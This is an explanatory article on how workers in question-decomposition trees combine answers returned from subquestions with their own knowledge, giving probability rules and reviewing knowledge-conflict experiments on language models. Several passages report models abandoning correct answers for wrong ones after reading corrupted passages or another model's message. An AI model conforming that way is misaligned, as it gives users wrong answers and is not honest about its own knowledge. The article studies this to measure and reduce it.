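# How workers in a question-decomposition tree weigh returned answers against their own knowledge

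## What does a worker in a decomposition tree do with the answers it gets back?

Question decomposition is a method for answering a question that is too large for one person or AI model. A worker splits the question into subquestions, passes each one to another worker, and writes an answer once the replies come back. Those workers can split their questions in turn, forming a tree. The root is the original question. A worker that asks a subquestion is the parent, and the worker that answers it is the child. A worker that answers without asking any subquestions is a leaf. All of these workers, whether people or models, are called node workers.

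In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sketch a decomposition tree for comparing two designs for a city's public transport. The worker at the root asks which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The worker on cost asks about construction, maintenance and disruption, and the worker on construction looks for comparable projects and estimates their cost. Each parent then has to combine the answers it receives, which takes judgement as well as addition. For example, a worker must decide how to trade costs now against costs later.

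No worker sees the whole problem. A child usually gets its subquestion without being told its purpose, and the parent usually gets back the child answer without the reasoning behind it. Designers accept these limits because the full material may be too long for any one worker to read, and because small steps are easier to check. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), which applied the method to questions about scientific papers, uses "supervision" to mean this checking of individual steps. But the limits make it hard for a parent to decide what to do when a child answer looks wrong. It can defer (give the child answer precedence over its own knowledge), override (give its own knowledge precedence), or spend more effort investigating.

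### Where the idea comes from

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first posted in January 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if Hugh had the machine, so Hugh in effect consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on. A reader asked what such a system could do with ten levels, and ten questions and one day of thinking per person. A full tree of that shape would take about 1.1 billion working days. Christiano guessed that it might get from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic.

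The non-profit Ought gave the idea its usual name, factored cognition, which means breaking reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a person with 15 minutes, a computer and 100 fast assistants. Each assistant is as capable as that person, also has 15 minutes, and gets 100 assistants of its own. Ought later ran experiments with people.

Christiano and Ought saw the tree as a way to train AI systems on tasks that no person can judge unaided, such as setting economic policy. In iterated amplification, the method of Christiano and colleagues, a human expert splits a question into parts, a model answers them, and the expert combines the answers. The model then trains on the combined answer, including any mistakes the expert fails to correct, and learns to predict it directly. The improved model answers the parts in the next round.

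Most research of this kind uses a program where the theory has a person, mainly because of cost. The 2018 experiments used a hand-written algorithm as the "expert" because even simple algorithmic puzzles took between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per task. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used language models in place of human judges to save money and time, and made about five million model calls. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) still uses weaker models as judges. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) gives similar practical reasons for using models as evaluators, because expert ratings are expensive and hard to scale. In the software behind *Factored Cognition Primer*, a tutorial from Ought by Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing (2022), swapping a model for a person takes a single command-line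 setting.

Replacing the person at a parent node with a language model may cause problems. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the usual training of language models suits them better to answering questions directly than to judging other people's arguments. If so, a model could treat the claims it receives differently than a person would.

Many systems are now designed to use models as the workers. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let a model call itself on pieces of a long text. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split its task as far as possible, into subtasks of one small step each, where a single uncorrected error can ruin the result.

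### What reaches the parent

*Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026) describes a typical two-level system for answering questions from Wikipedia. A main model writes subquestions that make sense on their own. Each goes to a separate model that starts with an empty context, searches, and returns a short answer with a few supporting snippets. After at most four rounds, another model writes the final answer from the question, the subquestions and the returned reports. The main model and the final model thus split the parent's job, and neither sees the searches themselves.

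This arrangement beat a single model working alone by 4.5 to 8.6 percentage points, depending on the model. But Cai and colleagues limited the influence of the worker's own knowledge as much as they could. They picked a final answerer that scored poorly without the reports and used them faithfully, and they dropped 256 of 4,125 test questions because the main model had answered them without asking anything. Their gains therefore come from a tree whose last worker had little knowledge of its own to weigh against the reports. Few experiments inside a real tree address what happens when a knowledgeable parent disagrees with the answers it receives.

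The wording that accompanies a child answer also matters. In the *Factored Cognition Primer*, the parent's prompt presents child answers as "relevant background information" to use "where helpful", without specifying how far to believe them. When Stuhlmüller and colleagues asked a model directly how the dietary supplement creatine affects cognition, it answered that creatine improves cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other forms of dementia. With one layer of subquestions, it answered that the effect is mixed, and with two, that it is inconclusive. The parent plainly deferred to its children, but the tutorial does not score the answers, so the example does not show whether it should have.

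### A wrong answer from below

Suppose the root question is "Did the same country put the first animal and the first human being into orbit?" The parent asks one child which country put the first animal into orbit, and another which country put the first human being into orbit.

The second child correctly returns "the Soviet Union, with Yuri Gagarin", but the first wrongly returns "the United States, with the monkey Albert II". Albert II reached space in 1949, but on a rocket that came back down without orbiting. The first animal in orbit was the dog Laika, launched by the Soviet Union in 1957. If the parent knows this, it will correctly answer "yes" at the root if it overrides the first child's answer, but wrongly answer "no" if it defers.

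Models do sometimes give up a correct answer for a wrong one they are given. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports that all 14 models tested correctly answered "Laika" without a search tool, but several switched to "Albert II" after reading corrupted search results. A worker reading a child's answer is in much the same position as a model reading search results.

The child could instead return "the Soviet Union, with Laika" while the parent remembers Albert II, having confused the first monkey in space with the first animal in orbit. The parent would then get the right answer only if it deferred to the child rather than overriding it.

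The two situations can look identical to the parent. In both, it holds one answer and receives a different one with no working to inspect. Advice such as "trust yourself when you are sure" doesn't distinguish them, because a parent can be just as sure of Albert II as of Laika. To tell them apart, it needs to know how often children of this kind are right, how often it is right itself on such questions, or the result of a check.

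Christiano and colleagues built checks into their hand-written expert. One of their puzzles asks for the length of the shortest route between two points in a network. The parent asks a child for the first stop on the route, then looks up whether that stop is next to the starting point. If it isn't, the parent returns a question mark. Otherwise, it asks for the remaining distance, adds one, and returns the sum without checking that distance. The check is easy because these lookups always return the truth. A parent answering a question about Laika may not have such a reliable source.

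### What the conflict is about

In the Laika example, the parent can already answer the subquestion, so it can compare its own answer directly with the one it gets back. Automatic decomposition often produces such subquestions. In the creatine example, the model's first subquestion was "What is creatine?"

A parent may also not know the answer to any subquestion but still have a view on its own question. Suppose it has never heard of Laika or Albert II but vaguely remembers that the Soviet Union was first at everything in orbit. It receives "the United States" for the animal and "the Soviet Union" for the human. Neither reply contradicts anything it knows, but together they imply "no" where it expected "yes". This is harder to handle because, to keep its belief, the parent must assume that at least one child is wrong or that the replies do not combine as it thought, and it has no indication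 of which.

Children can also contradict each other. If the parent had asked two children which animal was the first to orbit the Earth, one might return Albert II and the other Laika. The parent would know that at least one answer was wrong, even if it had no opinion of its own. In a similar case, one child answered that creatine improves cognition in healthy adults, and another that the research was inconclusive. The hand-written expert of Christiano and colleagues returns its question mark in such cases, which passes the uncertainty up the tree.

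Research on language models sorts disagreements somewhat differently. As *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) summarises it, a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues distinguishes these knowledge conflicts:

- context-memory conflict, where text in front of the model contradicts what it learned in training (its parametric knowledge);
- inter-context conflict, where two pieces of that text contradict each other;
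- intra-memory conflict, where the model's trained knowledge is inconsistent with itself.

A parent that knows about Laika and reads "Albert II" faces a context-memory conflict. The parent with the vague memory of Soviet firsts faces one too, but the contradiction appears only after it has combined the replies. When two children contradict each other, the parent faces an inter-context conflict. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) examines this kind of conflict between sources with equal authority, which two children usually have.

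Intra-memory conflict, which shows up when a model gives different answers to the same question worded differently, may be common in decomposition trees. Many trees use one model for every role. If a parent and child in such a tree disagree, and the child has looked nothing up, both answers come from the same trained knowledge and neither is clearly better informed.

### Trusting a fact and trusting an inference

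A parent can be right to accept every child answer and still reach a false conclusion. Cai and colleagues give a case in which the root question asks for the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. A small model in the parent's role asked for Hugh's mother when it needed his father, and the child correctly returned Anne Livingstone. The parent then asked about Anne's parents, and the final answer was Helenor Hay instead of Margaret Montgomerie. Trusting the child answers less would not have helped, because they were all true and the fault lay in the parent's questions.

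The same can happen with the animals in orbit. A child might correctly return that the United States sent Albert II into space in 1949, before any Soviet animal orbited the Earth. If the parent concludes that the United States had the first animal in orbit, the error is in the parent's inference. A parent that notices a problem and discards the child's answer has rejected a true fact instead of correcting its own inference.

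The two kinds of trust can be tested separately. Stuhlmüller and colleagues asked a model how likely it was that six was the right answer to a short arithmetic problem about sharing cookies. Six was correct, but the model gave it a probability of only 7%. When they included the working, the probability rose to 32%. When they asked only whether the last step was correct, assuming the earlier ones were, it was 84%. The model could follow the last step even though it could not vouch for the whole solution. It needed no working to judge a fact it knew well, and gave "Munich" a probability of 0.05% as the capital of Germany. The example comes from a 2022 tutorial, and current models would find the arithmetic trivial, but the difficulty is general. A parent can judge a bare answer most easily when it already knows the subject, which is also when it least needs the child's answer.

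### Right and wrong, above and below

For a question with a definite answer, what deferring or overriding does depends on who was right beforehand.

| Parent's own answer | Child answer | Parent defers | Parent overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong: harmful adoption | Right |
| Wrong | Right | Right: helpful correction | Wrong: harmful override |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

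In harmful adoption, the parent replaces an answer that would have been right with a wrong one from elsewhere, as when it knew about Laika but wrote Albert II. In helpful correction, it replaces a wrong answer with a right one. In a harmful override, it rejects a right answer in favour of its own wrong one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) has a similar table for how people use AI advice, in which a helpful correction is "Correct AI Reliance" and keeping a right answer against wrong advice is "Correct Self-Reliance". The table also includes cases where the person and the adviser both began wrong but the final answer is right. A parent could reach such an answer by investigating, instead of simply deferring or overriding.

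Corrections and harmful adoptions both occur in practice. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) studied models that receive another model's message and found both in all 25 of its experimental conditions. (In that title, "override" describes what the message does; in a tree, it describes what the parent does.) *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) studied debates among five models and identified 487 cases in which a model gave way only after reading another's full reasoning. The model went from wrong to right in 146 of them, went from right to wrong in 166, and was wrong before and after in 175. These proportions may not hold in a tree, because the cases are a selected group and a child's answer often arrives without reasoning.

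Counting such outcomes requires knowing what the worker would have answered alone. Experimenters therefore usually put each question to it without the outside answer as well, which also gives its solo accuracy, the share it gets right unaided. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) divides its questions in just this way. It counts abandoned right answers only among questions the model first got right, and corrected ones only among those it first got wrong. Applied to a tree, this gives two rates:

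- harmful adoption rate = P(final answer wrong | own answer right, child answer wrong)
- helpful correction rate = P(final answer right | own answer wrong, child answer right)

A worker's discrimination is its helpful correction rate minus its harmful adoption rate. A worker that accepts 90% of the right answers it would have missed on its own, and 40% of the wrong ones it would have avoided, has a discrimination of 50 percentage points. A worker that always defers scores 100% on both rates and one that always overrides scores 0% on both, so each has a discrimination of zero.

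## How much weight should a child answer get?

A parent can do better than always deferring or always overriding only if it defers to the child in the right disagreements. Probability theory gives an exact rule for choosing them when the parent knows two numbers: p, the probability it puts on its own answer before seeing the child's, and r, the child's reliability (the share of questions like this one that the child gets right). The simplest version of the rule also assumes that their errors are independent, so a mistake by the parent makes a mistake by the child no more or less likely.

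### One disagreement

Take a yes-or-no question on which the parent thinks "yes" and the child returns "no". Exactly one of them is right. Before the answers came in, the chance that the parent would be right and the child wrong was p(1 − r), and the chance of the reverse was (1 − p)r. The odds that the parent rather than the child is right are therefore

p(1 − r) / ((1 − p)r)

These odds fall below 1 exactly when r is greater than p. So the parent should defer if the child's reliability exceeds its own confidence, and override if it doesn't.

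Suppose r is 0.8. A parent with p = 0.7 compares 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 with 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Its own answer now has a probability of 0.14/0.38, or about 0.37, so it should defer to the child. A parent with p = 0.9 compares 0.18 with 0.08. Its own answer now has a probability of 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, so it should override the child, though with much less confidence than before.

The philosophers Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, defend the same formula for people who learn each other's degrees of belief. If the parent puts probability p on its answer and the child puts q on it, the parent's new probability is pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)). With p = 0.9 and q = 0.2 this again gives 0.69, whereas averaging the two numbers would give 0.55. The difference matters even more when parent and child agree. If they put 0.7 and 0.8 on the same answer,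 averaging gives 0.75, but the formula gives 0.90, higher than either began with. Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy and think it reasonable, since two people with separate grounds for a belief support each other.

The rule is only useful if p or r varies from question to question. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) works through the case of two experts with fixed accuracies, both better than chance. The best way to combine them is to always follow the more accurate one, so combining them is no more accurate than using that expert alone. Now suppose a parent is right on 90% of the questions where it is sure and 60% of those where it is unsure, in equal numbers, and its child is right on 80% of both. The parent alone gets 75%, and always copying the child gets 80%. If the parent overrides when sure and defers when unsure, it gets 85%. Its helpful correction rate is then 80% and its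 harmful adoption rate 40%, a discrimination of 40 percentage points.

### More than two possible answers

Most subquestions have many possible answers, so both workers can be wrong. Suppose there are m options and errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones. If the parent is right, the child had a (1 − r)/(m − 1) chance of giving the wrong answer it gave. If the child is right, the parent had assigned a probability of only (1 − p)/(m − 1) to that answer. The parent therefore compares p(1 − r)/(m − 1) with (1 − p)r/(m − 1). The m − 1 cancels, so the parent should still defer exactly when r exceeds p. Some probability moves to answers that neither worker gave. With four options, p = 0.7 and r = 0.8, the parent's answer ends at 0.33 and the child's at 0.57, while the other two options share the remaining 0.10.

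Real errors cluster on particular wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Albert II looks like a popular mistake. Suppose the parent puts 0.7 on Laika and spreads its doubt evenly over three other animals, but 87% of the children that miss Laika say Albert II. The comparison becomes 0.14 × 0.87 for Laika against 0.24 × 1/3 for Albert II, or about three to two in favour of Laika. The parent should now override the child, even though the child's reliability (0.8) is higher than the parent's confidence (0.7). This works only if Albert II makes up a smaller share of the parent's doubt than of the children's errors. If it also made up 87% of the parent's doubt, the 0.87 would cancel and the parent should defer.

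### Children that make the same mistakes

With several children, the parent can add up the weights behind each answer, including its own, and choose the answer with the larger total. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) builds on a 1982 result by Nitzan and Paroush for yes-or-no questions. If errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best rule gives each voter a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is that voter's accuracy. A parent with accuracy 0.9 has a weight of 2.20 and a child with accuracy 0.8 has a weight of 1.39, so it takes two such children who agree to outvote the parent.

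The weight two agreeing children should get depends heavily on whether their errors are independent. If each child is right with probability 0.8 and their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and both are right with probability 0.64. If both contradict a parent that is 0.9 confident in its answer, the probability that the parent is right falls to 0.36. If the children always err together, the second adds nothing, and the probability stays at 0.69, where the first child's contradiction left it. Between these extremes, a correlation of c between their errors raises the probability that both are wrong and the probability that both are right by 0.16c each.

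| Parent's p | Contrary answers, each with r = 0.8 | Probability that the parent is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | One child | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | One child | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | Two children, independent errors | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | Two children, error correlation 0.39 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | Two children that always err together | 0.69 |

The correlation of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models from seven families on judging how one sentence bears on another, such as whether it follows from it or contradicts it. By a standard formula, k voters with an average error correlation of c are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)c) independent voters, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. In the example above, two agreeing children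 should change the parent's answer only if their correlation is below about 0.22. The correlations between pairs of Kohli's models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so whether the parent's answer should change would depend on which two models were the children.

Choosing children from different developers makes their errors somewhat less correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured an error correlation of 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 across families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random errors. Pairs from the same developer agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, so more accurate children may also be less independent.

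A group can still be useful when its members share errors. The *SynthAVE* panel of 21 judges was worth only about 2.6 votes, yet it beat every individual judge. Kohli's panel did no better than its best member, within the noise, and a majority of 15 models on Colombian law scored 84.3% while the best single model scored 90.5%. A parent with one clearly superior child may therefore do better to use that child's answer than to take a majority vote. Kohli also tried cleverer ways of weighting the votes, but they recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

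### When parent and child are the same model

When one model fills both roles, parent and child tend to share mistakes. The worker that is more accurate overall is still the one to trust when they disagree, because it is right more often in those cases. Let p and r now be the shares of some set of questions that the parent and the child, respectively, get right. Questions that both get right count equally towards p and r, so the share that only the parent gets right, minus the share that only the child gets right, is always p − r. Correlation between their errors does affect how often the more accurate worker is right when they disagree. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.8, the parent is right in 69% of yes-or-no disagreements if errors are independent, and in 80% if their correlation is 0.39.

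For two copies that have read the same material, p equals r, so the rule favours neither. The parent may also have counted the child's opinion already. Suppose a model answers "Laika" in nine runs out of ten and "Albert II" in the tenth, and the parent's confidence of 0.9 in "Laika" reflects this. The parent should then expect a copy to answer "Albert II" one time in ten, so getting that answer gives the parent no new evidence about the animal. If it treated the copy as an independent child with r = 0.8, it would count the same beliefs twice, and its confidence would drop to 0.69 after "Albert II" or rise to 0.97 after "Laika".

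Whether repeated runs add anything depends on how a model's errors are distributed across questions. A model that is right 80% of the time might have an 80% chance on every question, which would make its runs as good as independent children. Or it might always be right on 80% of questions and always wrong on the rest, and then a second run would only repeat the first. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out that runs of a fixed model with the same prompt are independent for any one question. But if the model has less than an even chance on that question, more runs make a wrong majority more likely. A parent that sees only the verdicts cannot tell whether a unanimous group is right or wrong.

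Measurements suggest that many models tend to repeat their answers. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which used models to stand in for individual voters, Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama for 84% to 90%. Using five runs instead of one produced no detectable improvement for the worst-represented group. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that eight attempts at a competition mathematics problem are equivalent to only 2.6 independent attempts if their errors have a correlation of 0.3. It also concludes that giving each attempt a different strategy does not solve this problem.

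### When the child has read something else

A copy is much more useful if it has read a text that the parent has not, because its answer then reflects evidence from outside their shared training. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that, for opinions about objective chances, Easwaran and colleagues' formula in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own, even if you never see that evidence.

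The child's reliability, r, now depends on how accurate the source is and how accurately the child reports it. If a source is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions and the child reports it correctly 90% of the time, r is 0.86 (0.95 × 0.9, plus 0.05 × 0.1 for cases where two errors cancel). A parent with p = 0.7 from memory should defer to the child and one with p = 0.9 should not, even though parent and child may be the same model.

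Two children who found Albert II on the same web page mostly provide one piece of evidence, because an error on the page would mislead both. The parent may also have seen that page in training. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies this problem for human experts, whose opinions depend on one another because they know some of the same things.

The parent can also look for new evidence itself. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the rate at which it passes right answers, divided by the rate at which it passes wrong ones. For the parent with p = 0.9 and a child with r = 0.8, the odds on the child's answer are 0.08 to 0.18. If a search confirms 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a confirmation triples those odds and raises the probability that the child is right to 0.57, so the parent should now defer. The calculation requires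 the check's errors to be independent of the child's. Another copy with the same misconception would pass the wrong answer as readily as the right one, so its check should not change the odds.

### Numerical answers

For a number, the parent need not choose between its estimate and the child's. It can take an average, with each estimate weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its typical error). If the parent's estimate is x with variance V and the child's is y with variance W, the combined estimate is

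(x/V + y/W) / (1/V + 1/W)

and its variance is 1/(1/V + 1/W). Suppose a parent in the public transport example expects construction to cost £500 million, with a typical error of £100 million. The child returns £400 million, with a typical error of £50 million. The child's variance is a quarter of the parent's, so its estimate gets four times the weight. The result is £420 million, with a typical error of about £45 million, slightly better than the child's alone.

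This weighting is best if both estimates are right on average and their errors are independent. If both workers habitually underestimate building costs, the average will be too low. Correlated errors also change the weights. In this example, a correlation of 0.5 would give the parent's own estimate no weight, because it would add nothing to the child's. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, much as with Kohli's judges.

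An extreme disagreement should make the parent doubt the stated errors. If the child returned £4 million, the formula would give £103 million, a figure that neither worker's evidence supports. The child more likely used the wrong units or answered a different question.

### Can a child answer make a parent worse?

On average, extra information cannot hurt an agent that is free to ignore it and uses it well. I. J. Good published a well-known proof of this in 1967, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes earlier versions by Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson. *The Value of Knowledge* (Skyrms) gives the argument in a few lines. Without the information, an agent must pick one action for every possible case, but with it the agent can either keep that action or pick the best one for each result. Its expected outcome is therefore at least as good, and better if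 some result would change its choice.

In the examples above, the parent with p = 0.7 rises to 80% accuracy by deferring to a child with r = 0.8. The parent with p = 0.9 gains nothing from one such child, because it would keep its own answer whenever they disagreed. With two independent children, it should switch only when both contradict it. Switching replaces a right answer with a wrong one on 3.6% of questions and a wrong answer with a right one on 6.4%, which raises accuracy from 90% to 92.8%.

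Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) defines one source of information as more informative than another if, for any decision, it allows every result that the other allows. By this standard, a child's answer with its working is at least as informative as the bare answer, because a parent could skip the working. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* uses Blackwell's work and Ronald Howard's 1966 work on the value of information as a benchmark for messages between models. It subtracts a model's accuracy without a message from its accuracy with one, and interprets a negative result as a sign that the model cannot freely ignore the message.

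But some kinds of harm occur even when the parent is perfectly rational. With p = 0.7 and r = 0.8, such a parent makes harmful adoptions on 14% of questions and helpful corrections on 24%, so harmful adoptions are part of the best available policy. This policy also lowers accuracy on the questions the child got wrong, since the parent does not know which those are. A parent falls short of the benchmark only if it loses accuracy over all questions, whether the child was right or wrong.

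Even then, an inability to ignore the message is only one explanation. The parent may instead have misjudged r. If it is right 90% of the time and believes its child is right 95% of the time, it will always defer. If the child is really right 70% of the time, following the rule correctly will lower the parent's accuracy by 20 percentage points. The theorem guarantees a gain by the agent's own estimates, which may be mistaken. Skyrms also notes that getting the information must not change the situation, and recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it. A long report could similarly harm a model by crowding out other text it needs.

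### When the parent does not know p or r

In practice, a parent has to estimate both numbers. Berend and Kontorovich consider an agent that knows only how often each expert has been right in past trials, and show that no rule is best for every set of true accuracies. Estimation is especially awkward with small samples. A child that was right in three trials out of three has an estimated reliability of 100%, which would give it infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich offer a more cautious weight for such cases, the observed share of correct answers minus one half, but it cannot take full advantage of a single excellent expert. A Bayesian parent would start with a range of possible reliabilities. If it considered every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, then after three correct answers out of three it would give the next answer a 0.8 probability of being correct.

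A track record also has to come from similar questions. A child that is right about 95% of capital cities may do much worse on questions about firsts in spaceflight, and a parent deep in a tree may ask something no one has asked before. The child could state its own confidence, but Easwaran and colleagues warn that how strongly someone believes a claim generally differs from how reliable they are in making it. This warning also applies to the parent's p. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found hard science questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude models both answered wrongly with high confidence, often choosing the same wrong option, though the sample was small.

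The parent must also base r on what it knew about the child's reliability before seeing the answer. The parent's reasons for doubting Albert II are already included in p, so lowering r because the child answered Albert II would count those reasons twice.

Experimenters can avoid some of these difficulties by supplying the numbers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) read a model's confidence from its output probabilities and told it how accurate its adviser was, so they could calculate the ideal response. Opposing advice moved the model about 2.6 times as far as it should have.

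An exact estimate matters less when p and r are close. If the parent is right on 85% of questions and the child on 80%, always deferring to the child lowers accuracy by only five percentage points, though such losses can build up over many levels. Large uncertainty is harder to deal with. If a parent's own confidence is 0.8 and it can only place r between 0.6 and 0.95, then under the rule it should override the child if r is 0.6 and defer if r is 0.95. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not carry over to agents whose probabilities are ranges, so such a parent has no guarantee that even a free answer is worth having.

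## When do language models accept a wrong statement in their context, and when do they override it?

Under the rule above, a parent should defer only when its child's reliability exceeds its own confidence. Researchers have rarely tested inside a tree how language models handle conflicts between their context and their own knowledge. They have mostly given models passages like those a search tool returns. A model reading such a passage faces the same choice as a parent, although the passage is usually longer than a child's answer and was not written in reply to the model's question.

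### How the experiments work

In a knowledge-conflict experiment, the experimenter first asks the model a question with no other text and records its answer. The experimenter then finds or writes a passage that supports a different answer, adds it to the prompt and asks again. Switching from a right answer to the passage's wrong one is a harmful adoption, and switching from a wrong answer to the passage's right one is a helpful correction.

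An experiment needs both true and false passages to measure whether a model can tell them apart. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring every passage when all are false, or by accepting every passage when all are true. The prompt also matters, because a model told to answer from the passage is only following instructions when it repeats a false statement.

A model's first answer may also be little more than a guess. To test for this, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, had each model write a short justification of its answer, then showed it that justification as evidence and asked again. Some models still changed their answers, on 2% to 17% of one set of questions, and Xie and colleagues discarded those cases.

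### Two early results that seemed to disagree

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer in real passages with another name, date or number. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

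Their main model was T5, which predates ChatGPT and which they had trained to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They counted only questions that it answered correctly with the unaltered passage. After the swap, a version trained on a general set of questions still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and a version trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time. The general version gave the inserted answer on at most about half of the questions. Many of its other responses matched neither answer, so the contradiction often made the model lose the right answer without adopting the inserted one.

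T5 relied on memory more when its training passages often lacked the answer, and very little when they always contained it. This resembles what a sensible parent would do, since a model that has seen many useless passages has reason to assume a low r. Larger models also relied on memory more. Among the familiar questions that a model answered with either the original or the inserted answer, Longpre and colleagues found that the share of original answers rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. Adding altered passages to the training data cut this share from 27% to 2% on one set of familiar questions.

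Two years later, Xie and colleagues tested eight newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. The same models kept or abandoned their own answers depending on the form of the contrary evidence. When the researchers swapped words as Longpre and colleagues had, the models mostly kept their own answers. In one altered sentence, London was the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." But when the researchers had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting the contrary answer, the models usually accepted it. One passage gave the capital of the Kingdom of France as Néma, a town in Mauritania, and cited a French government website. With two contrary passages and none supporting the model's own answer, ChatGPT kept its answer in about 4% of the cases where it gave either that answer or the contrary one, and GPT-4 in about 9%.

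The passages therefore explain much of the disagreement. A word-swapped passage often contradicts itself, so a model that rejects it may be reading carefully. The models also differed. T5 had trained on many of the test questions or close relatives of them, so its memorised answers were probably unusually strong. When Si and colleagues (2023) applied the swapping method to GPT-3 models, the models kept their original answers less often than T5 had, according to *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024).

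The high acceptance rates reported by Xie and colleagues show how readily the models deferred to contrary passages, but combine helpful corrections with harmful errors. The models had first answered many of the questions wrongly, including about half of the larger set in GPT-4's case. For example, one model named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the contrary passage correctly named Otto Preminger.

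### Evidence on both sides

Another experiment by Xie and colleagues is closer to a question-decomposition tree, where parents often receive several answers. They gave the models passages on both sides of a question. With one passage for each answer, GPT-4 chose its own answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT 43%. With two passages for each, these figures rose to 75% and 63%. Even with twice as many contrary passages as supporting ones, GPT-4 kept its own answer half the time.

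Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But some of this behaviour follows the rule in the previous section, because equally good evidence on both sides cancels out and leaves a parent with its original belief. GPT-4 also kept its own answer more often on popular subjects (about 80% of the time for the most popular), where a model's memory is likely to be best.

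The order of the passages also affects which answer some models choose, which is harder to justify. Llama 2 7B, a small open model, chose its own answer 33% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 83% when the contrary passage came first. Order had a similar effect on PaLM 2 but hardly any on GPT-4. With a parent like Llama 2, the answer at the root could depend on which child replied last.

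Irrelevant passages also made the models less likely to give their own answers. The models had firm answers to all of these questions, yet after reading a single irrelevant passage, ChatGPT gave its own answer only 10% of the time and chose "uncertain" 72% of the time. A child that answers the wrong question could likewise make its parent abandon a correct answer.

### ClashEval

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured both kinds of switch with over 1,200 questions on drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places, each paired with a passage that contained the answer. They then corrupted the passages to varying degrees, multiplying most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moving years by up to a century in either direction. For names and places, they wrote slight, significant and comical variants. Bob Green, for example, became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

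They tested six models that were current in mid-2024 and prompted them to use the retrieved text to answer the question. The first two columns of figures below cover questions that the model answered correctly before reading a wrong passage. The third covers questions that it answered wrongly before reading a correct one.

| Model | Kept its right answer | Adopted the wrong answer | Adopted the right answer | Discrimination (percentage points) |
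|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% | 32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% | 23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% | 8 |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% | 0 |

The first two columns do not add up to 100% because models sometimes gave a third answer. The last column is calculated from the others and counts third answers as losses. Llama 3 gave a third answer on 26% of the questions where it had been right and the passage was wrong, which is why it shows no discrimination.

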